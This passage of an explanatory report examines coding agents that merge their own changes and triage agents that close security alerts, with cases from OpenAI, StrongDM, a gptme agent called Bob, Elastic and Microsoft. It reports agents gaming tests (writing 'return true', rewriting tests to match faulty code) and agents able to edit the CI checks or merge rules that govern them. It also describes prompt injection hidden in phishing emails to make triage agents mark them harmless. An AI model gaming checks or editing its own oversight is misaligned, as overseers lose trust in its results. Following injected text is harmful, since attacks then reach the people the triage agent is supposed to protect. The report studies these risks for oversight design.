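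Mawer also argues that classifiers should only add reviewers, never remove them. A team could still use fixed path rules to exempt its help pages from human approval, and have a classifier request a reviewer when an edit looks unusual. An attacker who tricked the classifier through prompt injection would then gain nothing beyond what the path rules already allowed. The team would save less time, though, because low-risk changes to ordinary product code would still need a reviewer.

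Anthropic's `/ship` command lets developers use Claude to open a pull request and look after it for up to seven days. According to Osmani (2026) in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, the command will not commit changes to `CLAUDE.md`, `REVIEW.md` or anything in the `.claude/` and `.github/` folders, so the developer has to commit those separately. This safeguard prevents accidental edits to the rules, but it does not determine who has to approve deliberate ones.

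That protection has to come from GitHub's settings. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, part of the company's training material, warns that separation of duties holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval, because GitHub can count a bot's review towards the required number of approvals. It recommends requiring review from code owners. A team that names people as the owners of its policy and instruction files can keep Claude from approving changes to the rules it follows, as long as administrators don't bypass branch protection.

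## Teams whose coding agents merge their own changes

With Claude Approvals, one agent approves what another agent or a person wrote. Some teams also allow self-merges, where an agent merges its own change. A team at OpenAI, the security company StrongDM and the project behind the open-source agent Bob have each described how they let agents finish changes without a human reading them.

### OpenAI's product written entirely by Codex

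In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started an internal product with an empty repository and a rule that Codex, the company's coding agent, would write every line. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that, five months later, the repository held about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, along with some outside testers.

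A million lines in five months is about 6,700 a day, including tests and documentation, so reading all of it would have been a full-time job.

An engineer describes a task. Codex writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents to review it too, and revises it until none of them objects. Engineers may read the pull request but don't have to, and Codex often merges it.

The team put much of its judgement into automatic checks. For example, each part of the product has fixed layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters reject code that breaks this rule, and their error messages explain how to fix it. Codex can also start a separate copy of the product, operate it in a browser and read its logs to confirm that a fix works.

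Few checks block a merge. If a test fails only now and then, the team often merges the change and deals with the failure in a follow-up run. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He concedes that merging this way would be irresponsible in a team that produces less.

Under the earlier cost rule, long waits count against review, but high output doesn't reduce the loss from an incident. That loss is small here mainly because the product is an internal beta. High output can also increase the loss. At ten merges a day, a fault that stays hidden for a week has about 70 newer changes on top of it, and some may depend on it. The argument is therefore strongest for faults that show up quickly.

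Lopopolo doesn't list any files or types of change that Codex is barred from merging. The agent should consult a person when a task requires judgement, but it has to recognise those cases itself. Codex also writes the CI configuration and the linters, so it can alter the checks on its own work. The team learns of bad merges from users' bug reports, logs and background agents that look for code that breaks the team's rules. Lopopolo's account is good evidence that agents can build a usable product this way, but it doesn't show how often they break it, because he gives no figures for reverts, defects or incidents.

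### StrongDM's hidden scenarios and simulated services

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. Its three-person AI team, formed in July 2025, adopted rules that people must not write or review code. McCarthy (2026) calls the result a software factory in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. He doesn't describe how code is merged, but the rule against review excludes approval by a person who has read the code.

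The team first relied on ordinary tests, and the agents found ways to pass them without writing correct code. One was to write `return true`, which makes a function give the same result for every input. If a test only checks that an administrator can open the customer database, a function that gives everyone access will pass. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

StrongDM therefore describes what a user would do from start to finish and often keeps these scenarios outside the codebase, so that the coding agents can't tailor their work to them. In one such scenario, a new employee might ask for access to a spreadsheet, receive it, and lose it again after moving to another department. A language model judges whether each run would have satisfied the user. The team calls the overall score satisfaction:

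satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each. If 49 always succeed and one always fails, satisfaction is 980 / 1,000, or 98 percent. But the failing scenario might be the one that tests whether a dismissed employee loses access. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing. That could catch the fault, but the company does not publish its criteria for a pass.

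The agents also receive feedback from each round, so their code may gradually come to fit that set of scenarios even if the agents never see them. The set then becomes a weaker test of how the software handles new situations.

Running thousands of scenarios an hour against real services would exceed their usage limits, so the team had agents build imitations of six services, including Slack, the login service Okta and Google Drive. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking*, Willison (2026) describes a visit to the team in October 2025 and, as he understood it, the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Taylor, who created the imitations, later explained that they had to work with the popular libraries developers use to connect to the real services. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team also compares each imitation with the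 live service until it stops finding differences. If the real service later changes, or differs in a way nobody tested, the software can pass every scenario and still fail for customers.

McCarthy doesn't list any parts of the product where unreviewed code is prohibited. Scenarios can expose a bad change before release, but he doesn't explain how the team finds bad changes that pass them. He also gives no figures for defects or incidents.

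### Objections to StrongDM's method

StrongDM published one result, CXDB, so outsiders could inspect its code. The program has about 32,000 lines and stores agents' conversation histories. In the Hacker News discussion *Building Attractor*, an engineer who had read a few files listed several likely bugs and poor design choices, but was not sure that any was a bug. In one place, the program searched the text of its own error messages to determine its next step, so rewording a message could change its behaviour. Elsewhere it ignored errors and carried on with a default value. A scenario could easily miss such a fault if the error never occurred during the test.

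The team replied that it had decided only days earlier to publish the code and would have agents look for these weaknesses. It also acknowledged that human experts could still generally outperform the models.

Willison was surprised to see unreviewed code in security software. He also questioned the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. At the illustrative $40 per review used earlier, $1,000 a day would pay for 25 human reviews, although StrongDM's spending also covers writing and testing the code.

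Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) asks who would be liable if an access system failed because of an error no person saw. Customers could ask how StrongDM tested its product, but no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. The article also warns that the agents writing the code and the agents judging it may miss the same errors.

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, 2026). By June, two of the AI team's three founders had left to start a company that helps others build such factories (Commoncog, *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A*, 2026).

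### Bob's merge rights

Bob is a largely autonomous agent built on gptme, an open-source agent framework. The claims below are the project's own, taken from posts published under the agent's name.

Bob's creator, Erik, couldn't review its pull requests fast enough, and by early March 2026 half of its work sessions ended because everything was waiting for him. *Earning Merge Authority* (Bob, 2026), published on 10 March, announced that the agent could now merge its own changes to documentation, tests and CI configuration. The post counts five layers of protection:

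1. A script checks that Bob wrote the pull request, that it belongs to Bob's own repository, that all CI checks pass and that Greptile, an AI code reviewer, has reviewed it.
2. The script uses file paths to determine the type of change, and one file outside the permitted types is enough to block the merge.
3. Some files always need a person's review, including passwords and the instruction file `CLAUDE.md`.
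4. A monitoring program looks for eligible pull requests every ten minutes and merges them.
5. A log records every merge.

Only the first three can stop a bad change. The monitoring program carries out the merge, and the log helps Erik find a mistake afterwards.

According to the post, the agent earned these rights through its record of more than 1,700 sessions and a 98.6 percent acceptance rate for its pull requests. Meta also bases a runbook's rights on its record, but it judges that record by incidents and reverts, and a runbook can lose its rights automatically. Acceptance by one overloaded reviewer is weaker evidence than incident and revert counts, and neither of Bob's posts describes an automatic way to withdraw the agent's rights.

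Six days later, *Autonomous PR Management* (Bob, 2026) described a different set of rules.

| Type of change | 10 March | 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Bob may merge | Bob may merge |
| Ordinary documentation | Bob may merge | Bob may merge |
| Internal scripts and tools | Needs a person | Bob may merge |
| CI configuration | Bob may merge | Needs a person |
| Blog posts | Bob may merge | Needs a person |
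| `CLAUDE.md` | Needs a person | Needs a person |

The new rules also let the agent, Bob, merge changes to working code. But they prevented it from weakening the CI checks that its own pull requests had to pass, which had been possible under the old rules.

Bob may still be able to merge changes to its own merge rules, much as Claude could under a careless approvals policy, unless other settings protect them. Neither post's list of protected files includes the written policy or the script that controls what Bob may merge. The second post's example is a pull request that changes another script in the same folder.

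The second post's argument that a change works if its tests pass is also weak, because a test that no longer checks anything passes too.

The project found one fault in the merge script. The script counted unresolved comments from every earlier review, so a pull request could stay blocked even after Bob had repaired the code and a second review had found nothing. The fault was safe because it only blocked merges, but it took a while to notice. The corrected script counts only comments from the latest review, so an unrepaired problem found in an earlier review no longer blocks the merge if the latest review misses it. AI reviews can miss such problems, as Anthropic's fifty-round pull request showed.

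Bob's first post reports that the share of blocked sessions fell from 50 to 20 percent, with no bad merges or reverts. But the comparison covers only ten sessions, about one day's work, and the post appeared on the day the rights took effect. Bob's second post describes a merge on 16 March as the first to go through the complete process, so the absence of bad merges or reverts in the first post is based on very little activity. The log is meant to reduce Erik's weekly check to 30 seconds, which is long enough to spot an unexpected file in the list but not to find a mistake in a change that passed every check.

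### Stripe's Minions and human review

People review every pull request that agents write at the payments company Stripe, according to *Stripe Deploys 1,000+ Weekly AI-Generated Pull Requests With Minions* (2026). Some reports, including this one, still suggest that the agents merge their own changes. It opens by claiming that the agents, called Minions, "autonomously generate and merge" over 1,000 pull requests a week.

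Stripe's *Minions* describes a process in which an engineer usually starts an agent with a Slack message. The agent works in an environment cut off from the internet and the live service, writes the code and prepares a pull request. If the engineer likes the result, they open the pull request and ask another engineer to review it. If tests still fail after the second CI run, the work goes back to the engineer who started it.

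In the second part of the series, Stripe reports merging over 1,300 pull requests a week that were written by agents and reviewed by people. Bernhardt, an engineering manager, confirms this in a statement quoted by InfoQ (2026). At the earlier rough estimate of 40 minutes per review, 1,300 changes would take about 870 hours a week, or the working time of about 22 people.

### Fast correction and consistent checks

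Supporters of merging code that no human has read point out that human programmers are unreliable too. One commenter on Hacker News argues that companies already use tests, reviews and monitoring to catch programmers' mistakes, and that the same system works for agents if it removes faults faster than the agents add them. The commenter thinks recent models just about meet this standard.

Automatic checks are also more consistent than human reviewers. Once OpenAI's team has written a rule into a linter, the linter checks every change against it, while a reviewer may forget the rule or be too tired to notice a violation. An agent can also start a repair at night, when no colleague is available to approve it.

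The experience of HumanLayer, which makes a workspace for coding agents, counts against this view. In Dev Interrupted's *Why software factories fail without humans* (2026), HumanLayer's chief executive, Horthy, says the company ran a software factory for four or five months in which no human read the code. By November 2025 the code was so tangled that the company decided starting again would be faster than repairing it. HumanLayer sells tools that keep people involved, and newer models have since surpassed the one it used, Claude Opus 4.1. Still, this is the most direct evidence of what happened to a codebase under this practice. A count of reverts could have missed the problem because no single change had to be bad enough to undo.

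### Misunderstandings, copied errors and unread code

An agent that misunderstands a task can write the same mistake into both the code and its tests. Suppose an online shop asks for 30 products per page, meaning products that customers can buy. If the agent includes sold-out items and writes a test that only counts the products, the test will pass even though the page is wrong.

StrongDM judges the coding agent's work with scenarios the agent hasn't seen. These can catch a mistake in how the code handles a sold-out product, for example, if one of the scenarios includes such a product. Commenters on Hacker News object that code contains far more decisions than anyone can write down in advance. For instance, two operations might each finish within their time limit but slow each other down when a user runs one straight after the other.

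Errors can also spread through the codebase. Lopopolo reports that Codex copies existing patterns, including poor ones. His team used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. It wrote its preferences into the repository as rules, and background agents now regularly look for violations and propose small corrections. Most take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. These corrections can contain a bad pattern once somebody has recognised it and written a rule against it, but Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how coherent the design will remain over several years.

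The loss of people's knowledge of the code, already a concern at Anthropic, is harder to repair. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, calls it "comprehension debt" and warns that it can build up while the tests keep passing. Stanford Law School's article warns that when such software eventually fails, nobody may know why or how to fix it.

OpenAI's team keeps design documents, plans and records of decisions in the repository, and an agent looks for outdated pages. This partly answers the earlier objection about design choices that nobody wrote down. But agents write these documents too, and an engineer who has never read the code will struggle to tell whether they are accurate.

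Osmani would let agents work without human review only where checks are easy to run, quick and hard to fake. His example, taken from Horthy, is a nightly job that corrects one kind of minor code problem and opens one small pull request. He would keep people reviewing changes to login systems, billing and public interfaces, where mistakes have serious consequences. By that standard, StrongDM's access software is a poor candidate for dropping human review.

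## Triage agents that close security alerts

Some companies let agents close security alerts without human review. But these alerts rarely meet Osmani's standard for unsupervised work, because no quick test can show whether an alert that an agent closed as harmless was a real attack.

A triage agent takes over the work of a Tier 1 analyst. It collects context about an alert, such as who owns the laptop involved and where that person usually logs in, and compares the alert with past cases. It then reaches a verdict with a confidence value and either closes the alert or escalates it to a person. Elastic, which sells search and security software, has described how triage agents work in its own security team and in its product. The two have different rules for closing alerts.

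### How Elastic's own security team closes alerts

The team first tries to close alerts without AI. According to Elastic, a fixed workflow receives every alert and runs database queries to check for well-understood harmless causes. If an alert concerns activity from an internet address, up to 16 queries check whether the address belongs to known company infrastructure. When a query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert and tags it with the reason. This uses no tokens, the units of text that language model providers charge for.

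Fixed queries can also lead to alerts being closed wrongly. In the published example, the workflow closes an alert if someone logged in from the same address within the past 24 hours and the login service, Okta, rated that login low-risk. The query doesn't check that the login and the alert concern the same employee. If an intruder controls one computer in an office where everyone shares an address, the workflow could close the alert because of a colleague's normal login. Elastic's engineers tag each detection rule with the checks that suit it, which limits this risk only if the tags are right.

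If no query closes the alert, the workflow gathers context from more than 20 sources, including the user's recent login locations, other alerts from the past 72 hours and the outcomes of similar cases. An agent then labels the alert a true or false positive, with high or low confidence. The workflow closes the alert only if the agent labels it a false positive with high confidence. This usually takes less than a minute and uses about 50,000 tokens.

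For the remaining alerts, the workflow opens a case and calls specialised agents, such as ones for Mac computers or Amazon's cloud. These agents record what happened but are not allowed to judge whether it was malicious, so that their interpretations don't sway the final verdict. A final agent, which has no access to the underlying logs, reads the case and decides whether the activity was malicious. The workflow closes the case if this agent is highly confident that the alert is a false positive. Analysts receive the other cases, with a timeline and recommended actions, and decide what to do.

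### What Elastic's 92 percent accuracy measures

In another account of the team's work, Elastic reports that the share of correct AI verdicts rose from 60 to 92 percent without a change of model. The team gave its agents more context, including written instructions for each detection rule, staff records showing who had just joined or was about to leave, and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases. Analysts still confirm the verdicts in this process, often by clicking a Slack button marked "Close Case: AI Correct".

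The team counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. Alerts that software closes without an analyst have no analyst's reason to compare against, so the 92 percent figure doesn't measure how many of those closures were wrong.

The figure also depends on analysts forming their own opinions. When the AI was right only 60 percent of the time, analysts stopped reading its summaries and worked out the answer themselves. Now they check the AI's summary and can accept its verdict with one click. Part of the improvement may therefore come from analysts agreeing more readily, an effect measured in a trial at Microsoft.

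Triage agents can save money on each alert. Jewitt reports in *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* that investigating an alert from a Windows computer costs $0.69 with specialised agents and $3.42 with one general agent that loads instructions as needed. An analyst might spend 15 minutes on an alert, which would cost $15 at an illustrative rate of $1 a minute.

Specialised agents may also be more consistent. In a test on four Mac alerts, the specialised agent traced the chain of programs behind the alert every time, while the general agent did so twice. Jewitt cautions that these samples are small.

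### The auto-close setting in Elastic's product

Elastic's customers can use a simpler workflow, in which one agent classifies an alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Elastic gives conflicting accounts of whether the workflow closes alerts automatically by default. *Journey to AlertZero*, which introduces the feature, describes auto-close as off until the customer turns it on, but the product documentation, *Alert analysis workflow*, lists it as on by default for false positives with a confidence of at least 0.85. Customers should therefore check the setting before they attach the workflow to a detection rule.

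*Journey to AlertZero* recommends starting in shadow mode, with the agent adding only notes and tags, and then turning on auto-close for one rule at a time.

A threshold of 0.85 is hard to justify if the confidence is taken literally. It would mean that an alert at the threshold had a 15 percent chance of being something other than a false positive. Suppose an investigation costs $15 and would prevent a $20,000 loss if the alert were real. By the earlier cost rule, closing the alert unread pays only if the chance that it is real is below

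15 / 20,000 = 0.075 percent

or about one in 1,300. The threshold may still work if the model underrates its own accuracy on harmless alerts. To find out, a team has to check how often alerts with a given score turn out to be real.

### Microsoft's phishing agent

Microsoft built its triage agent for emails that employees report as suspicious. According to Microsoft, a preview version now also handles some cloud and identity alerts. The agent resolves alerts it classifies as false positives without human review, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as real.

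*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's own test of the agent. Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and had each sort 25 emails. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top of the queue. A third group got the same order but did not know an agent had chosen it.

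The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had judged 11 of them malicious, and the agent classified all 93 correctly. But 11 malicious emails are too few to show that the agent rarely misses one. An agent that recognises only 74 percent of malicious emails could plausibly get all 11 right, by the formula used for Vercel's reverts.

Microsoft measured lower figures on larger internal samples. The agent's recall, the share of malicious emails it recognises, was about 80 percent. Its precision, the share of its malicious verdicts that are correct, was also about 80 percent. At that recall, the agent would close about one in five of the malicious emails that employees reported.

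Bono also tested whether analysts would catch such mistakes. He labeled malicious emails "not malicious" and gave plausible reasons. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed 46 percent of the emails, while analysts who worked without the agent missed 17 percent.

He concludes that analysts gain little from checking emails the agent labels harmless, since they tend to agree with it. But analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54 percent of its mistakes, and those who saw no verdict caught 83 percent of the same kind of email. This is also a good reason to have people check some closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdict.

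The trial leaves some doubt about whether auto-closing lowers protection. Bono calculated what would happen if an agent with 80 percent recall closed every email it classified as harmless and analysts read only the rest. Together, the agent and analysts would catch 70 percent of malicious emails, compared with 79 percent for analysts working alone. After he adjusted for the analysts' experience, the estimated loss was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. Bono takes this as a sign that the agent does not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to rule out a larger loss.

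Microsoft's announcement of the agent's general release, *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025), overstates one result when it says that the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". In the trial, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time. Analysts without it already caught 79 percent of the malicious emails, so even a perfect system could have found only about 1.3 times as many. In Bono's least favourable scenario, with a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, analysts with the agent were 3.1 times as fast, which would still save a lot of work.

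### CrowdStrike and a university prototype

CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI Detection Triage examines endpoint detections, warnings from security software on laptops and servers. It gives each one a priority, a verdict and a recommended action. According to Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025), it works with Falcon Fusion, an automation tool that can handle detections and start a response, such as isolating a compromised computer. The amount of human involvement therefore depends on the workflows attached to the triage tool.

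CrowdStrike's triage system agreed with more than 98 percent of the triage decisions made by Falcon Complete, the company's team of analysts for hire. CrowdStrike also trained the system on millions of that team's decisions. If the analysts tended to dismiss a certain kind of attack, the system could learn the same mistake, which would then count as agreement. A CrowdStrike datasheet nevertheless presents the agreement rate as "+98% accuracy".

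*WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, provides evidence from outside these companies, though he built the system he tested. Fixed rules resolved 15 percent of 60 real alerts, and AI agents investigated the rest. For severe alerts or uncertain verdicts, a second agent argued against the first agent's conclusion. Investigations took 233 seconds on average, and analysts were satisfied with 90 percent of the results they rated. Sixty alerts are enough to test whether the reports are useful, but they may include only one real attack or none.

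| System | What software may close alone | Published result | Standard of comparison | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic's own team | Alerts that match a fixed query, high-confidence false positives | 92% correct | Reasons analysts chose when closing cases | Elastic |
| Microsoft's agent | Reported emails and other supported alerts it judges false | 100% on 93 emails, about 80% recall on larger samples | Expert graders for the 93 emails | Microsoft |
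| CrowdStrike's triage | Depends on the attached workflows | Over 98% agreement | CrowdStrike's own analysts | CrowdStrike |
| WARDEN | Known false positives and confident verdicts | 90% satisfaction | Analysts' feedback | Its developer |

### Two missed attacks in 10,000 alerts

None of these percentages is enough to judge whether an agent is safe. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts in a month, and 100 are real attacks. Its agent recognises 98 percent of the real attacks and 95 percent of the harmless alerts.

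| | Closed by the agent | Left for people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Harmless alerts | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,407 | 593 | 10,000 |

The agent cuts the number of alerts analysts have to read from 10,000 to 593 and raises the share that are real from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6.

The agent's accuracy is (98 + 9,405) / 10,000, or about 95 percent. An agent that closed every alert would miss every attack but still be 99 percent accurate, because 9,900 of the 10,000 alerts are harmless. The same problem affects tools that dismiss scanner findings when few of the findings matter.

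Agreement rates have this weakness too, as at Rewind. In the same queue, an agent that missed all 100 attacks and raised 50 false alarms would still agree with perfect analysts on 98.5 percent of alerts. Nothing suggests CrowdStrike's system is that bad, but ruling it out requires separate results for real and harmless alerts.

The two missed attacks are also hard to find afterwards. If analysts reinvestigate 100 randomly chosen closed alerts, the chance of finding at least one of the two is

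1 − (9,307 / 9,407) × (9,306 / 9,406) ≈ 2.1 percent

A clean audit is therefore likely, but it would prove very little. As with Intercom's pilot, a clean sample of 100 leaves an upper limit of 3.7 percent on the error rate. That would be about 350 of the closed alerts, more than three times the number of attacks in the whole queue. Analysts would have to reinvestigate about 7,300 alerts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two missed attacks, which would take more than 1,800 hours at 15 minutes per alert.

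### How to look for missed attacks

A triage agent can miss attacks and still have high accuracy, so a team needs to count missed attacks separately. *Journey to AlertZero* advises customers to watch these misses more closely than the length of the alert queue.

Analysts are more likely to find missed attacks if they choose the audit sample by risk. Suppose both missed attacks are among the 500 closed alerts with the lowest confidence or the most sensitive accounts. A random 100 of those 500 would include at least one attack 36 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for a sample of all closed alerts. Some of the audit should still be random, because an agent can assign high confidence to a wrong verdict about an ordinary account. Analysts should also judge the alerts before seeing the agent's verdict, because the verdict strongly influenced people in Bono's trial.

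Planted test attacks measure recall more directly. The security team carries out harmless imitations of real attacks and checks whether the resulting alerts reach a person. If the agent forwards 196 of 200 to a person, its estimated recall is 98 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 95 to 99 percent. No random audit of reasonable size could be this precise. But the tests cover only attacks the team thought to imitate, and real attackers may use others. The test alerts also have to pass through the fixed queries, since those close alerts too.

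A team can require a person to read every alert about its most important systems. The online shop might do this for its payment database, login server and administrators' accounts. If 5 percent of the 9,407 closed alerts concerned such systems, analysts would have about 470 more to read, which would take roughly 118 hours. Elastic's team already looks up which employees joined recently or will soon leave, to give its agents context. Another company could use the same kind of records to decide which employees' alerts a person should always read.

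Closed alerts should also be easy to find and reopen. If analysts discover that an attacker has taken over an employee's account, they can review every alert that software closed for that account. Elastic's tags show why a workflow closed an alert. Expel, a security monitoring company, explains in *View Your Auto-Closed Identity Alerts* how customers can tell from the closing comment whether its AI decided to close the alert.

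According to Elastic's *Manage detection alerts*, reopening an Elastic alert removes the stored closing reason. A team that wants to count wrong closures should therefore record the reason elsewhere before reopening the alert.

### Past closures as precedents

Triage agents are more useful when they have access to records of how analysts handled similar alerts. If a detection rule has produced 50 alerts and 48 were false positives, the next one is probably a false positive too. Elastic's agents also have access to cases in which an analyst overruled the AI, including the analyst's reasons. In one example, an agent detected that it had been overrating the severity of a certain kind of alert.

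A wrong closure can mislead the agent in the same way. In the earlier example of a login from a country where the company has no office, suppose the agent attributes the login to a business trip and closes the alert, but an attacker has stolen the employee's password. When the attacker logs in again the next day, the agent finds a nearly identical case marked harmless and closes the new alert with more confidence. By the end of the week, it has several precedents based on the same wrong assumption.

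Human confirmation may not stop this. In its prompt, Elastic instructs the agent to treat the analyst's choice and written summary as the truth. But if the analyst accepted the AI's verdict with one click, the agent may be treating the AI's earlier opinion as the truth. Elastic's investigation workflow also looks up the outcomes of recent cases, and its last agent can close cases alone. Unless the workflow excludes cases closed this way, another agent can use them as evidence.

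Feedback from analysts can also push agents towards closing more alerts. Analysts can correct the false alarms an agent sends them, but they rarely correct it for closing a real attack, because they don't see the alerts it closed. Planted attacks and audits also help by supplying some of the missing corrections.

Elastic's team limits the history to 30 days, so old precedents expire, but a precedent stays in the history if each new closure renews it. Microsoft gives people more control over what its agent learns. According to Microsoft, when an analyst changes a verdict on an email, the agent learns from the change only if the analyst chooses to teach it, and the analyst can preview the lesson before saving it. The system also checks for conflicts with earlier feedback, and an administrator can reject a lesson later. A wrong lesson could still affect many emails, but someone can find and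 remove it.

A team could also record whether a person investigated each alert independently, clicked to accept the agent's verdict, or never saw the alert. Only independent investigations would then count as strong evidence for later decisions.

### Text written by the attacker

Much of what a triage agent reads comes from outside the company. An attacker writes every word of a phishing email. Log entries can also contain text an attacker chose, such as a file name, a username or the name a program gives when it connects to a website.

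Triage agents are a target for prompt injection. A phishing email might contain text, hidden from the recipient, that tells the agent the message is an authorised security test and should be marked harmless. If the attack succeeds, the email is delivered and the agent closes the warning about it. Attackers have already compromised Cline, a coding tool, through a triage bot that strangers could write to.

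Gen Agent Trust Hub's *alert-triage* (2026) audited Elastic's alert triage skill, a set of instructions for an AI agent. It rated the skill safe overall but listed alert data as a possible route for prompt injection. Elastic recommends regularly attacking one's own agents to find such weaknesses.

Some of Elastic's agents have no tools and work only with the data the workflow gives them. The company overstates the protection when it claims that this prevents injected text from overriding their behaviour. An attacker can't use an agent without tools to run commands or fetch more data, but injected text can still make it write a misleading analysis, which the next agent then reads. If that next agent decides the verdict, the misleading analysis may be enough to change it.

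Fixed queries don't follow instructions, so instructions planted in an alert have no effect on them. An attacker can fool them only by matching the conditions they check, for example by working from a trusted address. A workflow could also send a person any alert that contains instructions to its reader, because ordinary log entries have little reason to include them. A false claim worded as a fact would be harder to filter out.

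### Alerts that people never read

A fair assessment of triage agents has to consider what happens to alerts without them. Zane describes analysts with more alerts than they can handle and strict response-time targets, who end up dismissing alerts without checking them properly. IBM's *Alert fatigue reduction with AI agents* describes alert fatigue as exhaustion that makes teams less responsive and effective. D3 Security's *5 Questions That Expose Whether an "Agentic SOC" Actually Works in Production* claims that 67 percent of companies' alerts go uninvestigated each day, but D3 sells security automation and gives no source for the number.

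Suppose the analysts in the invented example have time for only 593 investigations a month. They would reach about six of the 100 real attacks if they chose alerts at random, and 98 with the agent. Real teams start with the alerts marked most severe instead of choosing at random, but the agent could miss quite a few more attacks than two and still leave the company better protected.

Automation also lets a company look for attacks it would otherwise have to ignore. An earlier, query-based system at Elastic closed more than 3,000 alerts a day without human review. Investigating them by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take 750 hours a day, or about 94 people working eight-hour shifts. Elastic says the system let it use whole classes of detection rules that would otherwise have produced too many alerts. Even imperfect triage of a rule's alerts is an improvement over switching the rule off.

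This argument is weaker when a company already has enough analysts to read its alerts. It also supports ranking alerts as much as closing them. Bono attributes 83 percent of the gain in speed to the agent prioritising the queue and removing emails it considered harmless. A team could have the agent put the most likely attacks first and leave the other alerts open for analysts to read when they have time. The queue would look longer, but unread alerts would still be marked as unread, and no agent could later cite them as proof that similar activity was harmless.

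## Tools that dismiss code vulnerability findings

A wrongly dismissed scanner finding is in principle easier to discover than a wrongly dismissed security alert. The flagged code is still there for a team to inspect and test later, whereas the activity behind an alert may be over by the time anyone investigates it. But a team that dismisses findings automatically to save time has little reason to look at them again.

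### Why so many findings need no action

Source code scanners use static analysis, which examines code without running it. *ZeroFalse* (2025) explains that these scanners often assume every path through the code is possible, to avoid missing flaws. They then report any route by which untrusted input might reach a dangerous operation.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that stores a harmless text under one key of a table and a user's input under another, then uses the harmless text in a system command. The scanners CodeQL and Semgrep both warn that a user could inject a command, because they don't track which key holds which value. GitHub's Security Lab notes that such patterns are obvious to a human auditor but hard to write as a rule.

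Checking false reports takes a lot of time. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 alarms from a scanner at the Chinese technology company Tencent and found that 76 percent were false. The share rises above 90 percent if it includes the alarms they had to exclude from the study, mostly because code was missing. Developers need about 10 minutes to check an alarm, and a second reviewer spends another 10 minutes on each one that the first considers false.

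Dependency scanners compare a project's packages with lists of published vulnerabilities. The flaws they report are usually real, but the project may never use the faulty part of the package. The table shows three reasons for dismissing a finding at the online shop.

| Reason for dismissal | Example | What would make it wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| The report is false | The scanner warns that customers can alter a database query, but the query contains only fixed text | A developer adds customer input to the query |
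| The flaw is real but unreachable | A library has a faulty function that the shop never calls | Someone adds a call |
| The flaw is real but harmless here | An attacker could slow down a tool that runs only on developers' computers | The shop starts using the tool in its live service |

A tool that marks all three as "false positive" hides the fact that two of the flaws exist.

### Dependabot's auto-triage rules

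GitHub's Dependabot proposes updates to a project's dependencies and warns about known vulnerabilities in them. GitHub calls these warnings alerts, although they are findings about code, not signs of an attack. According to GitHub's *Dependabot auto-triage rules*, a preset rule dismisses some alerts before GitHub sends any notification. The rule is on by default in public repositories, and private ones can opt in.

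The preset applies to npm packages that a project uses only for development, such as testing tools. It dismisses an alert if the flaw belongs to certain categories in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness. These include some problems with resource management, program logic and information disclosure. GitHub reasons that attackers are unlikely to be able to exploit such flaws in a development environment, and that the worst effects are limited, such as slow builds.

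The rule is predictable, because no model interprets the code and anyone can look up the categories. But it considers only the type of flaw and the declared purpose of the package, not how the project uses the package. Development tools also run in CI, which may have access to passwords, so a flaw that discloses information could matter more there than on a developer's laptop.

Some organisations can also write their own rules, based on attributes such as severity, package name or CWE category. These rules can dismiss an alert indefinitely or until a patch is available (InfoQ, 2023). Dismissing an alert until there is a patch avoids pointless reminders, but it may hide a serious flaw that the team could have avoided by switching off a feature.

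Dependabot can reopen a dismissed alert when its data changes. GitHub's examples are a dependency that moves from development to production and a change to the published advisory that describes the flaw. Each automatic dismissal has its own closing reason and appears in the audit log, so a team can list them all if a rule goes wrong. In an unverified report in the discussion thread on GitHub's *Auto-triage rules for Dependabot*, one user said the preset had dismissed every open alert in a private repository, including alerts for Python packages, which it should not cover.

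### Semgrep's AI filter

Semgrep, the company behind the scanner of the same name, uses a language model to judge findings. Semgrep's *Auto-triage findings* names GPT-4 as the model and explains that the company's Assistant works from the code and a prompt written for the rule that produced the finding. The Assistant gives reasons for its verdict that a developer can check.

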